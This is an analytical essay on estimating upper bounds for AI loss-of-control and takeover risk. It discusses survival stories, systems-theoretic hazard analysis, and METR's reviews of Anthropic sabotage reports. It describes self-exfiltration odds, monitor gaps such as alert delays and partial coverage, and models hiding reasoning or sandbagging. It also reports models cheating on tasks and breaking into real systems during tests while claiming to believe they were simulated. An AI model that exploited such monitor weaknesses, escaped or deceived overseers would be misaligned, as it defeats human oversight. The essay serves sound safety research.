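Adding too many routes is a safe mistake in a bounding argument, because it only raises the upper bound on risk. A developer that wants a low bound has more reason to multiply too many stages, so reviewers should check the multiplication more closely than the addition.

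### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose estimating the risk by listing the ways humanity could survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, at least one premise must be false, and they describe two ways each could fail.

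1. *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
2. *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
3. *Alignment.* Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
4. *Oversight.* Some systems do have the goal of destroying us, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The paper compares these four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Disaster happens only if the holes line up, meaning that all four stories fail. Its probability is therefore the chance that technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that cultural plateau fails if technical plateau has failed, and so on through all four. The table shows some of the paper's examples. The upper rows give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

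| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist puts the chance of destruction at 0.5⁴, and the pessimist puts it at 0.9⁴. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine in the probability they give each story, but by a factor of 6,561 in the chance of destruction. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper reports a chance of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴).

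They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, because a lower figure requires great confidence in particular stories. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the risk under 5%, alignment and oversight must then save us in more than 75% of the remaining cases. They think this is too much to claim. A ban on research would have to hold even though every country and company gains by breaking it. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years, the period they consider. With a 0.1% chance of failure each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years.

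This approach requires optimists to explain what they expect to save us, which critics of disaster scenarios can otherwise avoid doing. But its figures are hard to compare with other estimates because of the long period they cover and their definition of destruction. That definition includes extinction, near-extinction and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems govern and leave people free in their private lives. An upper bound on this risk would therefore not cover every loss of control.

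In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the method tends to overestimate the risk because it leaves out some ways of surviving. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some completely outside human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a special case of oversight, but nobody in that world is detecting and disabling dangerous systems in the usual sense. Adding a fifth story called "everything else" would make the list logically complete, but Dung doubts that this helps, because we can't estimate the probability of scenarios we haven't thought of.

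The usual method of listing ways AI could destroy humanity has the opposite weakness, because the list will miss some and so underestimate the risk. Dung therefore recommends using both survival stories, which give upper bounds on the risk, and destruction stories, which give lower bounds. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

His point about omissions is right, and it is important for bounding arguments. If each story is enough for survival, destruction requires all of them to fail, so

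P(destruction) ≤ P(every listed story fails)

If an assessor calculates an upper bound on risk from a list of ways we could survive, the bound still holds when the list is incomplete, because an omitted way only makes the true risk lower than the bound. If the assessor lists pathways to disaster instead, any omitted pathway could push the true risk above the bound.

But the right-hand side is a ceiling only if the assessor has put a *maximum* on each chance of failure, and the problem with multiplying applies here too. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulties facing alignment and oversight overlap. For example, AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity are harder both to align and to control. Oversight is therefore more likely to fail once alignment has failed than it seemed beforehand. An assessor who gives oversight a 50% chance of failing without allowing for this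 may get a total that is too low, even though the list omits some ways of surviving.

Multiplying stages still requires a judgment about unlisted disasters, because an assessor who claims that oversight would succeed at least half the time has to believe that the overseers would also stop attacks nobody has described. Anthropic assesses its safeguards against its eight listed pathways, so it still needs a separate term for the risk they don't cover.

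The same caution applies to the lower bound. Carlsmith's 5% would be a floor only if none of his six probabilities were too high, and he doesn't claim that. His figure and the moderate optimist's 6.25% can't be combined into a range for the risk, because his is a best guess about the years to 2070 and the optimist's is an illustration covering thousands of years.

### What listing does to a judgement

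Psychologists have found that how a question is divided affects the answers people give. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Their experiments confirmed that people judge a possibility more likely when it is "unpacked" into its components, and less likely when its alternatives are unpacked. People think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

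One possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, the researchers asked participants to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. The digit was plainly arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added to more than 100%.

Both sides can use this result. Soares unpacks failure into many separate failures, and a reader will probably find ruin more likely after reading his list. Cappelen and colleagues unpack survival and leave destruction as a single item, so their list should make readers somewhat more optimistic, if it has any effect, which would work against the overestimate Dung worries about. But these are extrapolations from questions about deaths and families. Support theory also concerns lists of alternatives, so it doesn't address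 how well people estimate a chain of stages. Unpacking can also lower the judged total when the components seem unlikely.

The experiments also do not show which description gives the better answer. If people assign a 60% probability to an event described briefly and 75% to the same event described in detail, at least one figure is wrong. It may be the 60%, if the brief description made them forget real possibilities.

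When adding up pathways, the most worrying case is the residual, a single item called "other" that covers every pathway the assessor has not listed and given full attention. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes how people judging one possibility out of several treat all the rest as a single residual. According to support theory, this makes the rest seem less well supported than if people considered them one by one. Experiments with shortened fault trees point the same way. A developer is therefore likely to overestimate the total for its listed pathways, which is a safe error, and to underestimate the residual, which is unsafe.

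An assessor could partly fix this by splitting up the residual as well. Instead of asking for one limit on "other routes", they could ask for separate limits on other routes that work through people, software, other companies and a slow loss of human oversight, and keep a last item for the rest. The sum will probably be higher than a single judgement, but it is better for a ceiling to be too high than too low.

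### When splitting a question helps

Other research compares people's answers with the truth. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied when it helps to break a quantity into factors, estimate each one and multiply. Their 280 participants made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Some estimated each quantity directly and others estimated its factors. They measured how many times too high or too low the answers were, so a perfect score is 1.

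| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error, direct | Average error, by factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Bushels of wheat the world produces in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 times | 6.9 times |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 times | 11.0 times |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
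| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 times | 46.8 times |

Splitting the problem improved the estimates for five of the six very large quantities, often enormously. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted this pattern. People have little feeling for numbers in the millions, so they do better with smaller numbers they can picture. When they already have a fair idea of the answer, the extra steps mostly add errors. The immigration problem went badly because people were as uncertain about each factor as about the quantity itself.

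The researchers name three conditions that favour splitting an estimate into parts: the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts do not all tend in the same direction.

The risk of an AI catastrophe clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the part being estimated. A developer can test how often its monitors miss planted sabotage, which is much easier than judging the overall risk of takeover. But Carlsmith's third premise, about the relative difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems decades from now, isn't obviously easier to estimate than his conclusion. The experiments also differ from this use of them because their participants estimated quantities that somebody could look up, while no one has scored estimates of AI takeover against the truth.

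AI risk probably fails the third condition, because an assessor who is too optimistic about monitoring will be too optimistic at every stage where monitoring matters. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two factors that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Similarly, six factors that are each 20% too low give a product of about a quarter of the right value. In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

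A sum is less sensitive than a product to estimates that are all too low. If a developer's maximum for each of eight pathways is a fifth too low, the sum is also a fifth too low, whereas a product of eight such factors would be 83% too low. This is a reason to use a long chain of stages within a pathway only where there is separate evidence for each stage. If a developer has tested its monitors but has only an impression of how well a model could carry out the later stages of an attack, it can set the probability that those stages succeed at 100%. This raises the ceiling, but the ceiling no longer depends on several impressions that are likely to be wrong together.

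## The view that loss of control does not divide into pathways

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what to multiply, but both assume that the problem has parts, each with a probability that an assessor can judge. Some safety engineers and philosophers doubt this. They argue that people could lose control of AI through interactions among many ordinary things that each look acceptable when examined alone. If so, a developer could set a correct maximum for every pathway on its list and still publish a ceiling that is far too low.

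### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson of MIT set out the engineering version of this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Safety engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of events in which one part fails and makes the next one fail. Leveson treats accidents as a problem of control. They happen when the people or machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits don't do so, whether or not any part has failed.

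Suppose an operator has to open a valve when a boiler's pressure gauge passes a red line. The gauge is accurate but updates only every five minutes, and the pressure can go from normal to dangerous in three. One day the boiler bursts before the gauge has shown anything unusual. The gauge, the valve and the operator all worked as intended, and tests of each would have found nothing wrong.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's theory to AI. (This is not the Barrett who drew fault trees for superintelligence.) They point out that engineers have already used her methods where the controller is less capable than what it controls. For example, a chief executive directs thousands of employees who together know far more than the executive does. Barrett and colleagues accept that an AI system may differ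 from a company in its speed and in how widely it could deceive people.

Leveson also found that controls often wear down over time. An organisation that has had no accidents becomes complacent, or its managers still picture the system as it was years ago. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. Investigators then tend to guard against that event, although another event would probably have had the same result before long. On this view, a list of pathways may be mostly a list of triggers, and a developer could block every trigger on it without removing the weaknesses.

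### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's theory comes with a method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented case. An intelligence agency has an AI agent read the group chats of terrorism suspects and flag any bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of what it flags and what it doesn't, and they can update it or take it out of service. The analysis has four steps:

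1. *Losses.* The assessor decides which outcomes are unacceptable, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to them. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified.
2. *Control structure.* The assessor draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to them. The overseers control the monitoring system, and they learn how it is doing from their samples and from other intelligence about threats.
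3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each thing a controller can do, the assessor considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't do it when necessary, does it when unnecessary, does it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. The overseers might leave a bad agent in service, update a good one needlessly, withdraw a bad one too late, or bring it back too soon.
4. *Loss scenarios.* The assessor works out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe action might fail to have its effect.

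In one of the resulting scenarios, the overseers tell the agent to flag every conversation containing a certain word. The agent learns that this would swamp the officers who check the flags, so it ignores the instruction. The overseers notice this in their samples and force it to comply, which raises the chance of missing a real plot. The agent wants to catch bombers as much as they do, and both the sampling and the correction work. The danger comes from the overseers misunderstanding why the agent disobeyed. Someone who had listed only the ways a hostile agent could let a bomb through would probably not have thought of this.

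Other scenarios are closer to the usual pathways. For example, the agent might work out which of its decisions the overseers will sample and behave well only on those. STPA covers this too, because it includes checking how the information that reaches a controller could be wrong.

Barrett and colleagues studied only the simplest arrangement, in which people directly oversee a system with an AI inside it. They left out groups of AI agents and systems that change their own training, where many people expect the worst problems. They also left open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no arrangement could control such an AI, trying to draw one might at least show its designers that they shouldn't build it.

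### What these methods find inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. They based their generic company mainly on documents published by AI developers, and assumed it already has monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent can reach. By their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

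The words "in time" matter because, in one of the STPA scenarios, safety staff shut down a copy of the agent after it has already done damage. The staff might make the right decision and then wait for approval, or the alert might sit in a queue. Under the published monitoring arrangements used in the analysis, a person may see a worrying case about 30 minutes after the agent has finished.

A delay like this could undermine a bounding argument. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of sabotage attempts, but a person sees each alert only after 30 minutes, and the agent can do irreversible damage in 10. An assessor who tests the monitor will find that it misses 1% of attempts, and may conclude that 1% of the harm gets past the company's safeguards. In fact all of it does, because the person sees every alert too late to prevent the damage.

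Their second method was to read the developers' published safety frameworks as a description of who is responsible for what, and they recorded about 50 gaps. For instance, the documents name an executive who can allow a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can withdraw that permission. The documents also describe rules about which commands an agent may run, without saying who keeps the rules up to date. Such people may exist, but the finding is only that outsiders cannot check whether they do.

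The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), asks whether normal variation in everyday work could add up to a loss of control even if everything works as designed. It produced four patterns:

- *Drift.* Staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review process while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once.
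- *A change of model.* The company replaces the agent with a better one overnight, while the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- *Saturation.* The agent writes more and more of the company's code, tests and documentation. Reviewers and later agents come to treat its work as normal, so any bias it has ends up in the tests that should reveal it.
- *Anchoring.* The agent explains each change it proposes. A reviewer who reads the explanation tends to check that the code matches it, instead of judging the code independently. Even careful reviewers do this.

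Nobody has yet confirmed that any of this happens. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, and they say other analysts could have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest many of the candidate scenarios. They did discard two patterns. One of these, in which an agent smuggles out data, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed.

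A more basic limitation is that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors. Most of Anthropic's eight pathways involve such a model, so the four patterns can't replace them. A hostile model could still exploit any of the four patterns.

Carlucci and colleagues also explain why they didn't estimate probabilities step by step. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records, but loss of control has no agreed set of steps and no past catastrophe to count. Tests of what models are inclined to do are still too immature to provide the probabilities. They didn't use fault trees because these trace accidents to failures of individual parts and need an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

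### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about society as a whole in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which we never recover. In the *decisive* kind, a single sudden event causes the catastrophe, typically involving a superintelligent AI pursuing a harmful goal. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions gradually make society more fragile, until one more shock causes a collapse.

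Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world might have recovered from the blackout if the earlier problems had not already weakened it.

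*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own institutions without a final shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI takes over more of the work, these institutions depend less on people, and ordinary people have less influence over them. The changes can reinforce each other, since whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. No single step is a catastrophe, and most may look sensible to the people who take them.

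### Why small harms never enter the sum

A model shows how adding up pathways can miss such a process. Suppose there are ten kinds of disruption, each with an independent 30% chance of happening in the next decade. Society can cope with up to four of them, but five or more cause a collapse. An assessor treats each disruption as a pathway and estimates the chance that it causes a collapse by itself. Each estimate is zero, so the sum is also zero. But the chance that at least five of the ten happen is about 15%. If the chance of each disruption rises to 40%, the risk of collapse rises to about 37%, while the sum stays at zero.

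The list of pathways left out a collapse caused by five disruptions together, which belongs in the residual. The division into pathways was therefore incomplete, but the union bound still holds, and nothing has shown that a complete division is impossible.

The assessor could in fact repair it by listing every group of five disruptions, because any collapse in this model involves at least one such group. There are 252 groups, and the chance that all five disruptions in a given group happen is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Adding these up gives

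252 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 61%

which is a valid ceiling, but four times the true risk. The groups overlap heavily, since a future with six disruptions contains six different groups of five. In the real world the assessor would also have to know how many disruptions society can take and how far each makes the others more likely.

Another difficulty is that a developer's report covers only its own models. If twenty companies' products each weaken society a little, each company can correctly report that its own products would not cause a collapse alone. Much of the process may also involve no misalignment. An AI that replaces a department of civil servants and does exactly what the minister asks is not misbehaving, so a total like Anthropic's would not include its effects, even with a larger allowance for unlisted kinds of misalignment.

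### What the critics' methods leave out

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her view. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how a regional crisis can become a global one. This supports her claim that shocks spread, but does little to show that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. She may be right, but she doesn't specify where the critical thresholds are or which warning signs would show that we were near one, so we can't yet use her account to estimate the size of the risk.

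Her story can also become a pathway. An assessor could split the future according to whether society becomes fragile, by some agreed measure, and then ask how likely a collapse is in each case. If there is at most a 10% chance that society becomes fragile, at most a 20% chance of collapse if it does, and at most a 0.5% chance otherwise, the total is at most

10% × 20% + 0.5% = 2.5%

This approach needs no list of disruptions and allows for any interaction between them. But there is no agreed measure of fragility, and no good evidence for any of the three figures.

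STPA is less of an alternative to listing pathways than it first seems, because its fourth step produces a list of scenarios. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no method is guaranteed to find every hazard. An assessor can also add many of STPA's findings to a fault tree. In the slow-alert example, the assessor would only need to replace the step "the monitor misses the sabotage" with "nobody stops the sabotage in time". STPA helped by leading someone to ask about time, but the ordinary arithmetic works once they have asked.

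The critics' methods don't produce a total either. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because estimates from public documents would look more precise than they are. That is honest, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know whether 50 gaps in its responsibilities are a serious danger or just poor documentation. A very safe company would probably have gaps too. Anyone who rejects a 1% ceiling because the division behind it is unsound still has to decide whether to go ahead, and without a number they may rely on an overall impression.

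### Where specialists agree

The two camps of researchers in this area overlap. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers on system-theoretic methods, as well as the September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues on how to model AI risk. That report draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts concentrated on misuse and only some kinds of loss of control, and people who attend a workshop on risk modelling probably think that risks can be modelled, so their agreement is weak evidence against someone like Kasirzadeh.

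Participants generally agreed that, for many questions, a model should break down the route from hazard to harm in some structured way. Most also expected the field to need several models, because different questions call for different ones and because a conclusion is more credible if models with different assumptions support it. Two models might give very different totals and still point to the same safeguard as the most helpful.

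They disagreed about how detailed a model should be, and found no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits each kind of AI risk. More detail can capture more interactions, but it also requires more numbers that nobody knows. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45. Most current models assume their quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

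Slow processes raise the same problem. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it can't directly represent how less human oversight leads to more reliance on AI, which leads to even less oversight. A modeller can get around this by giving each year its own copy of the network, with this year's reliance affecting next year's oversight. But if each copy has ten uncertain quantities, a ten-year model has a hundred, unless the modeller assumes they stay the same from year to year.

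The workshop also warned that many existing models may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some scenarios. Such models can still help in choosing between safeguards, but they are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. If a bounding argument adds up the maximum risks of only some pathways, the total is not even a lower bound, because each maximum may be higher than the actual risk.

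### How to test the disagreement

Researchers could apply both approaches to the same system and compare the results, but neither of the system-theoretic papers does this. Barrett and colleagues didn't compare their framework with others, and Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees on principle, without trying one. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier study by Simon Mylius, who found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but a careful list of pathways is a structured method.

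A fair test would give several teams the same internal documents about one developer's coding agent. Some teams would list pathways and others would use STPA, without seeing each other's work. Each method would need more than one team because two STPA teams could easily disagree, so a difference between one pathway team and one STPA team might be due to the people in them.

The most informative results would be the hazards that only the STPA teams found. The pathway teams would then try to add each one to their list and defend a maximum for it. If they succeeded, the original list was incomplete, but the threat does divide into pathways. If they couldn't set a maximum for one hazard without first knowing the state of all the others, the critics would be right about that system. The teams should also report how much the ceiling changed, because ten new hazards that raise it from 1% to 1.1%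 matter less than one that raises it to 5%.

The developer could then check both sets of hazards against its incident records. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are the kind of case to look for. They don't match any of the eight pathways, and an STPA team might have asked how anyone would find out that a test was mistakenly connected to the internet. But these break-ins are now too well known for a fair test, so the developer would need incidents the teams hadn't heard about.

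Testing the accumulative view would take different evidence, mainly on how well institutions recover between shocks. If they recover fully each time, small disruptions don't build up, and an assessor can reasonably consider each one separately. If each shock leaves them slower to recover from the next, the assessor needs a limit on the disruptions taken together. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations of these interactions, which could draw on studies she cites of how failures spread through power grids and financial markets. Researchers would first have to agree on what to measure for public trust or the quality of political debate.

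## Whether each pathway's maximum can be defended

Even if a threat divides cleanly into pathways, adding up their risk figures gives a maximum for the whole threat only if each figure is a true maximum for its pathway. A developer can't measure the risk of a catastrophe through repeated trials, so it has to argue from what it knows about the model and its own safeguards. It can argue that the model can't do the harm, that it is not disposed to try, or that people would catch it in time.

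A pathway ends in catastrophe only if the model tries, is able to succeed and gets away with it. Its probability is therefore

P(tries) × P(able, given that it tries) × P(nobody stops it in time, given both)

If, for example, the three maxima are 10%, 5% and 20%, the pathway's maximum is 10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%. If the developer doesn't trust the first figure and uses 100% instead, the pathway's maximum rises to 5% × 20% = 1%, but it no longer depends on knowing the model's aims.

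### Self-exfiltration

To escape, a model would have to reach its own weights, move a very large amount of data out of a guarded network, and find computers to run on. A developer can test whether a model can do these tasks, but the result shows only the minimum it is capable of. To defend a maximum, the developer also has to argue that the model was not holding back, and that better tools, more attempts or extra training would not have got much more out of it.

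Anthropic also compared the model with a human insider. It expected not to give Claude Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single employee, and it already protects its weights against some insiders. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* includes a first response to this comparison that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the text. In that response, METR mostly agreed but thought a model probably has many more places to look for a weakness than any one employee does.

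Evidence about disposition comes mainly from staged opportunities. Suppose researchers give a model 3,000 chances to start an escape and it takes none. At 95% confidence, it would take at most about 0.1% of such chances. If it later has a million real chances, it could still make about 1,000 attempts, so the test does little to justify the pathway's maximum unless most attempts would fail. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when it can tell that a chance is staged.

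Monitoring has to work before the weights are gone. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance that somebody notices in time and shuts the model down for good. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing. If the model keeps trying, the chance that it escapes before anyone notices is

2 / (2 + 5) ≈ 29%

Further attempts give both the monitors more chances to catch the model and the model more chances to succeed. The company can lower the figure only with stronger barriers or better monitors.

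METR agreed in March 2026 that self-exfiltration by Opus 4.6 added little risk, and had no significant objection to Anthropic's reasoning or evidence for this. It was less satisfied with the reasoning on diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and interference in governments, because Anthropic relied on its tests of the model's disposition. Anthropic's case on self-exfiltration seems to depend more on the model's abilities and on security. This makes it stronger for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic has to argue the part about abilities again for each more capable model.

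### The October 2025 review

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 made three general claims. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and accepted Anthropic's conclusion on all nine pathways. METR thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks if someone ran it a thousand times on each and took a vote among the answers. But it considered even that far below the ability needed for dangerous sabotage. Because the margin was so wide, Anthropic's conclusion about the risk could hold even if its estimate of the model's exact ability was wrong.

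The main dispute was about misaligned reasoning that a model never writes down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have had to devise any effective plan for hiding its motives without written reasoning, which was very unlikely given how badly it handled complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a motive may not be complex. A model might leave its aims out of its written reasoning by habit or because training had taught it to, and it might learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. The evaluations could not rule out these possibilities, so METR thought Anthropic had put too much trust in its alignment tests and monitoring.

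METR had some reason to be suspicious of the training. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

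In an earlier test, Anthropic's auditors had also found the hidden flaws that researchers planted in models. METR was not surprised, because these flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. To set a maximum, Anthropic would need to know how often its auditors miss rare and subtle flaws.

None of this changed METR's conclusion, partly because earlier models had caused no great trouble and partly because Opus 4's abilities were weak enough to make up for the uncertainty about its disposition. This second reason holds only while the abilities stay weak.

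### The March 2026 review

METR (2026) published its review of the report on Opus 4.6 on 12 March. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was unsure whether to accept that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

The evidence for a limit on the model's ability had become weaker. It rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, none of whom believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially answered differently, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it already possible, but they changed their minds when someone followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and also doubted that a small survey would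 reliably reveal a dangerous new ability.

Researchers also tested how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. They let it reason in a completely hidden space, and Anthropic called the score "an approximate upper bound" on its performance. METR expected that extra training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

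METR's early results suggested that Opus 4.5, the previous model, could sometimes get past monitoring with its written reasoning switched off. METR expected the same of Opus 4.6 but had not yet tested this.

As for the model's disposition, METR had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs while measuring its abilities, and Opus 4.5 in 5, but METR had not checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a task is very different from plotting a takeover, and METR did not treat the cheating as strong evidence of hidden goals. But Anthropic had not caught some of the milder misbehaviour METR knew of in its own assessment, so it could also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

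METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. At 10% coverage, even a perfect monitor would miss nine out of ten isolated attempts at sabotage.

### What public use can show

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This public use is evidence because users give a model more varied work than any group of testers can. If Opus 4.6 often caused serious harm, or could do far more than Anthropic believed, somebody would probably have noticed.

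Public use provides much weaker evidence against the kinds of sabotage on Anthropic's list. Hidden sabotage would not look like an incident. Public users also don't give a model access to Anthropic's research or its weights, so a model that misbehaved only with such access could never misbehave in public use.

The record is even weaker evidence about a more capable model. If developers trained both models in similar ways, it can support an expectation that their dispositions are similar, but METR was reluctant to rely on this even for neighbouring versions such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Based on what Anthropic told it privately, METR thought the changes between the two might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. The record also sets no limit on what a more capable model could do.

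Developers also need a maximum before they release a model, when it has no public record. Model 2 had no public record when Anthropic assessed it in August 2026.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

The absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody has searched for them thoroughly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that happened during misconfigured tests and had gone unnoticed for up to three months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not look for them until 23 July, when it found all three within a day. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

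The incident that Anthropic found in August is more of a problem for METR's argument from public use. In January, before METR's March review of the model, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. This happened in a test, so METR was not wrong about the model's public record, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in at the time of the review.

The tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to its public models, so the incidents do not measure how often that monitoring fails. Anthropic later tried several monitors on the transcripts. New monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model argued persuasively that it was in a simulation. A developer would get a very different maximum depending on which monitors it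 used to set its detection rate.

The incidents also weaken the evidence on disposition. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September it decided that Claude's statements about its beliefs had not justified such strong claims about what it actually believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might cause real harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped by itself during the original incident, but it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

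METR objected in 2025 that a model's written reasoning might not reveal its real motives, and here that reasoning seems to have misled Anthropic. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise they were given, so the incidents fall well short of the deliberate sabotage on its list. However, it admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a passage quoted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, it had concluded in April that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. Mythos 5 is a different model, but a method that can miss such behaviour in one model can't support a very low maximum for another.

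According to Anthropic, none of the models copied itself to outside computers. This is only slightly reassuring about self-exfiltration, because the models probably could not have reached their own weights if they had tried. The test machines had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

### Adding up verbal ratings

thezvi's complaint that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition applies to METR's reviews as well. METR calls the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary of its 2025 review and "very low" in the body, where it is discussing use inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. A reader can tell that the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

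This vagueness matters more when there are several ratings to add. Suppose an assessor rates each of eight pathways "very low":

| Meaning of "very low" | Ceiling for the eight pathways |
|---|---|
| At most 0.01% | 0.08% |
| At most 0.1% | 0.8% |
| At most 1% | 8% |

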